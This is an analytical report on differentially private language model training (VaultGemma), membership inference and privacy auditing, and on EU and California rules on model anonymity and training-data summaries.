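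Google also tested whether the model would reproduce its training text. The researchers took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (differing by at most 10%). Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some text in the same test. But Hayes and colleagues found that a model can reveal membership without reproducing any text, so the formal guarantee is better evidence of protection against membership inference than this test.

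VaultGemma is much less capable than a recent ordinary model of the same size. The table gives its scores on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

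Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training data of Gemma 2.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write Wikipedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those from Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before the real articles were written. When VaultGemma had not learned a fact, it often stated something false instead of leaving the fact out.

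### The cost in data and computing

Private training needs very large batches because the amount of noise does not depend on the number of examples in the batch. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614. With a clipping length of 1, the noise in each entry of the gradient is small, but its total length over a billion entries is about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000. The clipped gradients from 1,000 examples would add up to a length of only 1,000 even if they all pointed in the same direction. Google therefore used about 518,000 sequences per batch.

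A larger model has more parameters and so more noise in total. Training can still succeed when the noise is larger than the gradient, but the noise complicates the choice of learning rate. To save computing, developers often find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it, with standard adjustments, on a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the noise makes this method fail. They derived new adjustments that keep the ratio of noise to gradient the same in both models, and these worked in their tests on models including GPT-2.

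In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size, batch size and number of steps. They trained models with up to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, then used the results to predict the loss in other settings. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. At epsilons between 1 and 10, a good private run typically used between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20.

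VaultGemma's settings fall within that range. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps, or 53,000 tokens per parameter, and saw each sequence about four times on average. OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, processed about 4 trillion tokens.

Beyond a certain point, extra computing barely helps unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger epsilon. McKenna and colleagues predict that, with data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the loss stops improving at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of only 114 million parameters. They suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. These predictions extend well beyond the models they trained, but a modified version of their method predicted VaultGemma's final loss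 to within 1%.

### What a guarantee for one sequence leaves out

If a fact appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model can generally learn a fact that appears in many sequences. The noise added during training hides the contribution of each sequence, but the combined contribution of thousands can still be large enough to detect.

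Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had trained on 900 times. VaultGemma has a smaller epsilon and can still answer some trivia questions, presumably because its batches are much larger and well-known facts appear in many documents. The number of repetitions needed in one training run therefore doesn't reliably predict the number needed in another.

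Copies of a document also weaken its protection. Google deliberately sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. A one-sequence document with seven copies has an epsilon of 14 by group privacy, which rules out almost no attack. The same problem affects a person whose forum posts are spread across many sequences.

Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting everything from one user as a single unit when the developer knows which data belong to whom. This is possible for customer conversations but hard for web pages, whose authors are often unknown. It also would not cover what other people write about that user, such as a former colleague's post that mentions the user's illness.

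VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not cover its tokenizer. Google built the tokenizer without differential privacy for its earlier Gemma models and reused it, so the attacks on tokenizers by Tong and colleagues could still apply.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

The upper limit on epsilon proved for DP-SGD holds only if the developer's code does what the proof assumes. A mistake in the clipping, noise or random sampling could invalidate the guarantee without visibly affecting the model. *JAX-Privacy*, which describes the software Google used for VaultGemma, warns that these parts must fit together closely, but many training libraries keep them separate.

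A privacy audit tests the guarantee by attacking the model. The auditor creates test records, called canaries, and trains the model many times, sometimes with a canary and sometimes without it. A membership attack then tries to tell the two cases apart. As *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) shows, rearranging the limit that differential privacy puts on the TPR turns the attack's success into a lower bound on epsilon:

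ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, the ratio of the two is 20. When delta is negligible, epsilon must then be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. This result would disprove a developer's claim that epsilon is 2, but would not contradict a claim that it is 8.

This calculation ignores sampling error, which can be large because false positives are rare. A careful auditor replaces the TPR with the lowest value consistent with the results and the FPR with the highest. If the rates came from 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 without it, the lower bound on epsilon at 95% confidence would be about 2.3, which still contradicts a claimed epsilon of 2. With 100 models of each kind, the bound would be about 0.9. Few developers could afford to train even a small language model that many times.

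### Auditing with one training run

Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model with a single training run. The auditor creates many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by its loss. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the strongest signs of membership were included and those with the weakest were not, and can decline to guess about the rest.

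If delta is zero, each guess is right with probability at most:

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

An auditor who guesses whether each canary was in the training data can expect to be right at most 73% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 88% at an epsilon of 2. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, epsilon is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. The canaries are all in the same model and can affect one another, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the calculation is still valid because an independent coin flip decides whether each canary is included.

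In a test on an image classifier with a proved epsilon of 4, the audit gave a lower bound of 1.8, even though the auditor could inspect the model's parameters throughout training. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. *UniAud* (2025) notes that audits with one training run need less computation but lose some statistical power, especially when they use many canaries.

Later work has made these audits more powerful. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimisation to design canaries that are easier to detect. With a newer statistical procedure by Mahloujifar and colleagues, these canaries gave lower bounds several times higher than earlier canaries did. The improvement was less consistent at an epsilon of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

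*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates canaries for language models by having a model write unusually random text. Strange canaries help find the worst leakage, while canaries that resemble real records may better reassure people whose data are ordinary. An auditor can also insert the same canary several times to test how well the model protects a secret shared by a small group.

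An outside auditor usually cannot add anything to the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) therefore works with a finished model and fixed sets of members and non-members. Because records were not assigned to these sets at random, the sets may differ in other ways, as they did in the benchmarks that researchers split by date. The audit's result depends on how well the method corrects for those differences.

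### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a privacy claim is wrong. If a properly randomised audit gives a lower bound on epsilon above the claimed value, the proof or the code probably contains an error, although a test at 95% confidence will produce a false alarm up to 5% of the time. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that caught a bug in a private algorithm.

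No audit can show that a model is safe from attacks the auditor did not try. A lower bound of 0.5 on epsilon is consistent with a true value of 0.5, 8 or infinity. An audit of a model trained without differential privacy can find leakage but cannot set an upper limit on it. The VaultGemma technical report describes the test for memorised text but no audit with inserted canaries, so the model's epsilon of 2 depends on the proof and on Google having implemented the algorithm correctly.

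## When knowing membership harms a person, and what data protection law asks

Private training usually makes a model less accurate, so developers need to know how much harm it prevents. Some specialists in statistical disclosure control, the study of how to publish data about people without exposing them, argue that membership inference rarely harms anyone. Official bodies are more worried. Jebreel and colleagues, who share the specialists' view, note that the US standards agency NIST and the UK data protection regulator both treat membership inference as a possible breach of the training data's confidentiality.

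### The sceptical case

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether a model was trained on her neighbour Neil's record. Suppose she knows his age, job and postcode, and an attack indicates that a record with those values was in the training data. If the data cover only part of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same values, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everybody, Neil's record is certainly included, and Alice already knows that without an attack.

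When the data cover everybody, Alice may still hope to learn something else about Neil, such as his income. She can be sure of it only if all the records that match what she knows about him show similar incomes. Otherwise, she cannot tell which income is his.

Jebreel and colleagues, who include Domingo-Ferrer, call this the "membership paradox". They argue that an attack is a real threat only if it meets five conditions at once:

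1. The training data cover a whole population, the records that match the attacker's knowledge do not differ in the sensitive value, and the attacker could plausibly have that knowledge.
2. The model does not overfit. Its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
3. The model is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
4. The attack is reliable, with almost no false positives and a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.
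5. The attack is affordable. Having to train two or more extra models counts as a high cost.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, which other researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations were reliable by their standard. There was enough information to judge overfitting in 37 combinations. The target model did not overfit in 10 of these, and in only 7 of those 10 was it also good enough to deploy. No attack met conditions 2 to 5 together. They conclude that developers should usually avoid defences that reduce accuracy, since even a 1% drop can matter in healthcare. Where the data could expose someone, they recommend preventing overfitting, and also training on a sample of the data or replacing unusual values.

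The review is stronger evidence that many experiments were unrealistic than that deployed models are safe. It counted some attacks as failures partly because information was missing. For example, on Texas hospital stays, LiRA found 33% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 97% when one candidate in ten is a member. Jebreel and colleagues had no accuracy figures for the model being attacked, so they could not check whether it overfitted.

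The cost condition is also questionable because it counts extra models, whatever they cost to train. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits met conditions 2 to 4 and failed only because it needed 50 extra models. Such classifiers are among the cheapest models to train. (The attack identified only one member, so it was hardly a serious threat either.)

### Why attackers may not need certainty

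Alice may want to find out which population Neil belongs to, but the paradox assumes she already knows. Suppose a clinic trains a model on all its HIV patients. The data cover that population completely, but Alice does not know whether Neil is part of it. Both sceptical papers accept that membership can reveal a condition that everyone in the data shares, even if the records never mention it.

Two protections that the sceptics recommend do little in this case. If the clinic trains on a random half of its patients, it protects only the half it leaves out. Making the records more varied doesn't help either, because the sensitive fact is the one thing all the members have in common. Neil's deniability also depends on Alice knowing only a few common facts about him. If she has his genetic data or a long message he wrote, a match is much less likely to be someone else's record.

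Many attackers would act on a probable answer. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a job applicant attended an addiction clinic. If an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% flags the applicant, that chance rises to about 53%, and the employer may choose someone else. The applicant could plausibly deny having attended the clinic but may never learn of the suspicion. Nearly half of the applicants flagged this way would never have been patients, and they could be harmed too.

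Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain inferences can provide leads. They also define an effective attack as one that significantly shifts the attacker's beliefs, and a shift from 10% to 53% surely meets that definition.

An attacker can also use membership inference to learn unknown details of a record. Domingo-Ferrer describes an attacker who knows everything in a record except the diagnosis. The attacker writes one version of the record for each possible diagnosis, tests them all for membership and picks the version with the strongest signal. The same method could in principle recover a whole record, but the number of guesses grows quickly with the amount of unknown information. Domingo-Ferrer compares finding a record with 64 bits of information to guessing a 64-bit encryption key, which he considers infeasible. The method therefore threatens short records with a few fixed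 fields more than it threatens free text.

For free text, a successful membership attack is a poor predictor of whether a model will reproduce its training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. However, anyone who extracts a distinctive record from a model also learns that it was in the training data, so a guarantee that limits all membership attacks also limits extraction.

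### A clinic's model and a web-scale model

The argument that membership inference poses little practical risk is weakest when a clinic fine-tunes a language model on notes about patients with one disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis. An attacker may have to consider only the people of one town, and Domingo-Ferrer accepts that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable than pretrained ones.

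An attacker who holds a patient's full notes can already read the diagnosis. A more realistic attacker has a text that does not name the disease, such as a message the patient sent to the clinic, and tests whether the model was trained on it. Most experiments give the attacker the complete record, so they probably overstate what an attacker with only such a text could find out.

The sceptics are mostly right about models trained on much of the public web. Learning that a public page was in the training data reveals little beyond the fact that the developer copied it, and attacks on single pages from pretraining data seldom do much better than chance. This evidence comes from work other than the review by Jebreel and colleagues, which covered only classifiers and left language models for future research.

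Some public pages contain material that should never have been online, such as the medical records one person found in the LAION-5B image dataset. The harm comes from the records themselves, and hiding whether a model was trained on them would not undo it.

### Who wants the answer

Neil may want to know whether a company trained a model on his medical notes, so that he can object, but not want Alice to know. An author may want to know whether the company used their work, to support a claim for payment. If the company answered each request individually instead of publishing a list of members, only the person who asked would learn the answer.

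Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person ask an organisation whether it is processing personal data about them. If it is, the organisation must provide a copy of the data and explain, among other things, why it uses the data, who receives it and where it came from. A developer can answer by searching its own dataset, so the answer does not depend on the error rates of a membership attack. The developer also needs to check who is asking, because otherwise someone could get another person's data by posing as them.

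This right covers personal data and belongs to individuals, so a publishing company cannot use it to ask about its catalogue. It may also be hard to apply to text from the web, where many people share a name and a page can describe someone without naming them.

According to the law firm Hunton, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, considers that people must be able to exercise their rights over training datasets and over any model that is not anonymous. A person can therefore still ask about a training dataset that the developer has kept, even if the model is anonymous.

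The right of access may become narrower. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warns that the proposal would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they claim are abusive or excessive. An author who requests information to prepare a lawsuit might be refused on those grounds.

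### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators' decisions consistent, set out how to judge such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under the opinion, containing parameters instead of records does not by itself make a model anonymous. A model designed to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

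Other models trained on personal data are anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- the likelihood that someone would obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They must take into account the cost and time an attack requires, the available technology and any other information that would help the attacker. They must also consider direct access to the model, so a developer can't make it anonymous merely by withholding log-probabilities. But the conclusion may differ between a public model and one that only a few employees can use.

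The EDPB suggests testing models against membership inference, attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion (working backwards from a model to its training data) and reconstruction. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. It also tells regulators to check whether the developer used privacy techniques such as differential privacy, but it sets no maximum epsilon or attack success rate. If a developer cannot support its claim that a model is anonymous, a regulator may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

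CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include rare or duplicated records, overfitting, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data and training without differential privacy. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, which may still be needed when none is present.

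One of CNIL's examples is a model that recognises household appliances from energy use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may be unusually confident about them, and an attacker could use this to work out which homes supplied the data. CNIL considers tests necessary here, although membership would probably reveal much less than in the HIV clinic example.

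In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports after replacing patients' names with codes or taking similar steps. Simple queries to the model extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can use stronger attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately. Measuring it separately is more informative because pretraining and fine-tuning data can differ greatly in how sensitive they are and how much they leak.

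A developer can also place a model that is not anonymous inside a system that limits access and alters the model's outputs. CNIL accepts that use of the system may then fall outside the GDPR, but it always requires attack tests. If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new attack. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announces a joint project to build a tool for auditing the privacy of models.

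The Digital Omnibus could have changed which models need this analysis. According to Mondaq, the Commission proposed that pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace direct identifiers, should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot re-identify the people. A company that received the hospital's model but could not identify any patients might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

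EU member states rejected the new definition in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition still applied. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), instead included a new article on pseudonymisation. The article covers, among other things, passing pseudonymised data to someone who has, or can obtain, means reasonably likely to identify the people the data describes.

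### Comparing the legal test with attack measurements

Neither the EDPB nor CNIL specifies what value of epsilon, TPR or precision counts as "insignificant". CNIL refers only to "acceptable levels" of differential privacy. A fixed value would be hard to justify because each measure leaves out something the legal test requires.

Epsilon limits how much a model can change an attacker's odds that a person is a member, so the attacker's final certainty also depends on how sure they were at the start. Suppose a model has an epsilon of 1 for all the data from one person, with delta at zero. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that the person is a member can become at most 2.7% sure, while one who starts at 50% can reach 73%. A regulator might consider the rise to 2.7% insignificant but not the rise to 73%, although epsilon is the same.

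The legal test protects people, but a developer may state epsilon for a single sequence of text. A large epsilon also doesn't prove that a model fails the test, because differential privacy covers every possible attacker, while regulators consider only means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

Some people can be at high risk even when the TPR is low. Jebreel and colleagues report that LiRA identified 2.2% of members in a set of small photographs at an FPR of 0.001%. If an attack did equally well on a model trained on 100,000 people's records, it would correctly flag about 2,200 of them and wrongly flag about 1 in 100,000 non-members. The other 97,800 people in the training data might be safe, but the EDPB's test requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person.

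Precision depends on the pool of candidates, so a regulator would have to decide which pool is realistic, such as everyone in a country or the patients of one clinic.

The sceptics' 95% standard also cannot serve as the legal threshold. It counts an attack as a threat only if the attack is nearly certain to be right, while the EDPB asks whether the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant. The employer's attack on job applicants, with a precision of 53%, falls far short of the sceptics' standard, but a regulator could hardly call a 53% chance of having identified a real patient insignificant.

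Developers can use these measurements to support a claim of anonymity. The EDPB lists documents that regulators should check, including figures on the likelihood of re-identification and reports on who tested the model and how. A useful report would state what the attacker knew, the pool of candidates and the results for the most vulnerable people. The regulator would still have to judge whether the remaining likelihood of re-identification was insignificant.

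## What disclosure laws require and what developers have published

Regulators who judge whether a model is anonymous can ask to see a developer's internal documents, while everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of a model's training data, but neither requires them to list individual records.

### The EU duty

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include the leading language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Open models are not exempt. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

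The summary is separate from the technical documentation that developers must keep for the AI Office and national authorities. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) expect developers to meet most of the Act's requirements through confidential documents. An attacker would therefore normally see only the summary.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The table lists its main items.

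| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| All training data | Types of content, languages, latest collection date and a broad size band for each medium |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, with a general description of the rest |
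| Web pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on people's use of the model or its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data from paid labellers |

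A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public data the developer used in one medium, such as text. A developer that trained on 8 trillion text tokens from public datasets would have to name only the datasets with more than 240 billion tokens, so it could leave a one-billion-token collection of patient-forum posts unnamed. The template's item on user data also excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. The template therefore requires little detail about some of the small, sensitive datasets that membership attacks expose most easily.

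The rule for web domains requires developers to list the 10% of domains that supplied the most data, so a developer that crawled 20 million domains would have to list two million. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for each medium or all together, which could encourage them to disclose less.

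The Commission recommends that when a copyright holder asks about a domain that is not on the list, the developer say whether it scraped the domain and trained on its content. This resembles membership access, but it is voluntary and covers websites, not individual records.

### Trade secrets and personal data in the template

The Commission asks for more detail about some sources than others, partly to protect trade secrets. It asks for the least about licensed data because the copyright holders already know about it from their contracts. Developers do not have to publish the exact mixture of sources. They report only the total for each medium, in wide bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

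The Commission treats data protection as a reason to disclose more. A summary can tell people whether a developer trained on scraped web pages or on data from their use of its products, which may help them exercise their rights. Developers must still give people the information the GDPR requires. For private datasets that a developer does not name, the template asks for the nature of the content, such as whether it includes personal data, but not whose data it is.

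### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the developer trained on a particular work.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These requests covered the rules for general-purpose models more broadly. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks the summaries on its page *GPAI Training Transparency*. In early December, the Lab cited reporting by Euractiv that the Office was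 investigating whether developers had complied with the summary requirement.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summaries must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points and the collection dates. They must also state whether they used synthetic data and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information.

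California's question about personal information is more direct than anything in the EU template, but the law has no standard form and does not require a list of web domains. It requires only a "high-level summary", and developers can give the number of data points as a range.

The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the requirements are too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would unconstitutionally take its property. California replies that the summaries give factual product information that helps people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

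On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law while xAI's case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than most other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

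### What developers have published

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found no EU summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. All six have since published at least one. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries from developers of all sizes, and thought another 46 models needed one.

The next table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) with Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

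| Item | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model's release in the EU | 11 December 2025 | November 2025 |
| Date of the summary | 30 July 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | None |
| Web domains | Categories only, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Categories only, such as educational and government sites |
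| Dates of crawled data | About 2018 to August 2025 | "Knowledge cut-off" of January 2025, with no start date |
| Private datasets | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | Subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Google products, such as chats with Gemini Apps |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 models, among others | From Gemini 3 models, among others |
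| Filtering of personal data | Uses filters to reduce it | Describes none specific to personal data |

The Commission tells developers to publish a summary no later than the model's release. Both companies published theirs more than seven months late, shortly before enforcement began. The size band reported for text is also not very informative, because SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, falls in the same band as these two much larger systems.

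OpenAI ticked "no" for training GPT-5.2 on interactions with the model and "yes" for training it on interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT as an example. The answers probably differ because the ChatGPT conversations were with earlier models, as nobody outside the company could have chatted with GPT-5.2 before its release. A person who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used anyone's chats.

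The AI Accountability Lab reviewed 38 summaries from August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here!* and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not specify which version. The archive regularly adds new collections, so without the version, a reader cannot tell which pages were available to the developer. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but Anthropic's summary did not show whether the company had crawled Reddit. Anthropic does state elsewhere that its training data may include personal data from public web pages.

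The Lab graded each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-5.2's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Gemini 3 Pro's received a C+ and a C. Several smaller developers did much better, including the Swiss AI Initiative, which received an A and an A+ for its open model Apertus. The grades are based on up to 242 checks. For each check, an evaluator gives full, half or no marks, then weights the mark by importance.

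A high grade does not always mean that the public learned more about the data. Bria AI scored well partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The grades also don't show whether a summary is true, since the evaluators could not compare it with the training data. The grades are more useful for identifying evasive answers. For example, in a document about its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

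### Whether a summary identifies anyone's record

Neither OpenAI's nor Google's summary identifies a particular person's record. OpenAI's mention of Common Crawl comes closest, because anyone can check whether a web page is in that archive. But OpenAI filtered the archive and did not say which version it used, so a page found there may not have been in the training data. OpenAI also mentions ChatGPT, but users can learn from this only that OpenAI may have trained on their conversations, depending on their settings.

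A full list of domains could reveal more. Some people keep a blog or portfolio at a domain that contains their name, and listing it would show that the developer trained on something from the site. The list would also show that a developer had used a patient forum, although not which posts it kept. These risks are still hypothetical for the summaries in the Lab's August review, since none contained such a list.

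### Gaps between goals, enforcement and effect

The summaries are vague, which protects people from attackers but also keeps people from learning whether a developer used their data. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires. A description may help someone avoid products trained on any personal data, but a patient could learn whether a developer used their records only through membership access, which neither law requires.

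Shen and colleagues hope that better membership inference could let people check for themselves whether a record was in the training data, without seeing that data. But a stranger could use the same method, and a positive result would still not prove that the record was included.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what authorities can ensure. California's AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs could not collect those penalties, and would have to show that the missing disclosure cost them money. In the EU, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

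Even a willing regulator would struggle to check whether a summary is accurate, because a model's answers do not show how many records its developer used or whether anyone consented. Shen and colleagues compare these summaries with food labels, which regulators can test in a laboratory. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later abandoned such checks. Training data are harder to verify because regulators would need access to the data, and few agencies have the necessary experts.

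Accurate summaries may also change very little, which Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Consumers may not understand them, or may find that every good model uses similar data. Companies may respond unhelpfully. After a US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly state that its data "may include" personal information, whether or not it does.

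Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would leave out the decisions behind it. Outsiders do not know how companies' crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked institutional sites in English. A summary of the finished dataset gives readers little chance to question those choices.

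Orr's proposal need not create much privacy risk. A developer can explain why it favoured government websites without revealing anything about an individual. Publishing the exact selection rules is riskier, because someone with the original dataset could apply them to see which records the developer kept. If the developer trained on a random tenth of a public dataset and published the program and random seed it used to choose the records, anyone could identify every record used in training.

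### The case for withholding details

xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. This is plausible when a developer has found an unusual source or paid for an expensive dataset, but less so for well-known collections that everyone uses. Withholding the mixture also achieves less when a company publishes its tokenizer, which can reveal the rough proportions.

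Developers have become more secretive as competition has grown. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's (Open Future, *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, 2024). Developers may also want to avoid legal action, since, as Shen and colleagues point out, a frank summary can help copyright holders and privacy regulators bring cases against them. If the penalty for an inadequate summary is small, breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than complying with it.

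Open Future campaigned for a more detailed template and wanted developers to publish exact dataset sizes and proportions. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges. Exact proportions would help researchers understand what a model learned, but they could also help an attacker build a reference model.

A developer might therefore argue that fuller disclosure would endanger the people in its data. xAI's reported arguments do not rely on this claim. Membership inference research supports it for some kinds of disclosure, but hardly at all for the summaries developers have published so far.

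The evidence of privacy risk is strongest for releasing complete datasets, because anyone can then look up a record and find sensitive details, as with DataComp CommonPool. Publishing a full training recipe carries a smaller risk. Even with a model retrained on the same data mixture, the attacker in the OLMo 2 experiment identified only 3.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

The template requires dataset names, collection dates and broad size bands, which are far too little to rebuild a model's training mixture. The domain list could help an attacker choose which records to test, but membership is not sensitive for most public web pages.

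Privacy is a better reason to withhold a domain when the site is small and its subject is sensitive. Suppose an attacker has a post from a support forum for people with a rare disease and estimates a 1% chance that a model trained on it. The developer then names the forum and states that it used half the posts, which raises the attacker's estimate to 50% before any query to the model. If an attack with a TPR of 3.7% and an FPR of 1% then flags the post, the estimate rises to 79%. Without the disclosure, the same flag would have raised it from 1% to only about 4%.

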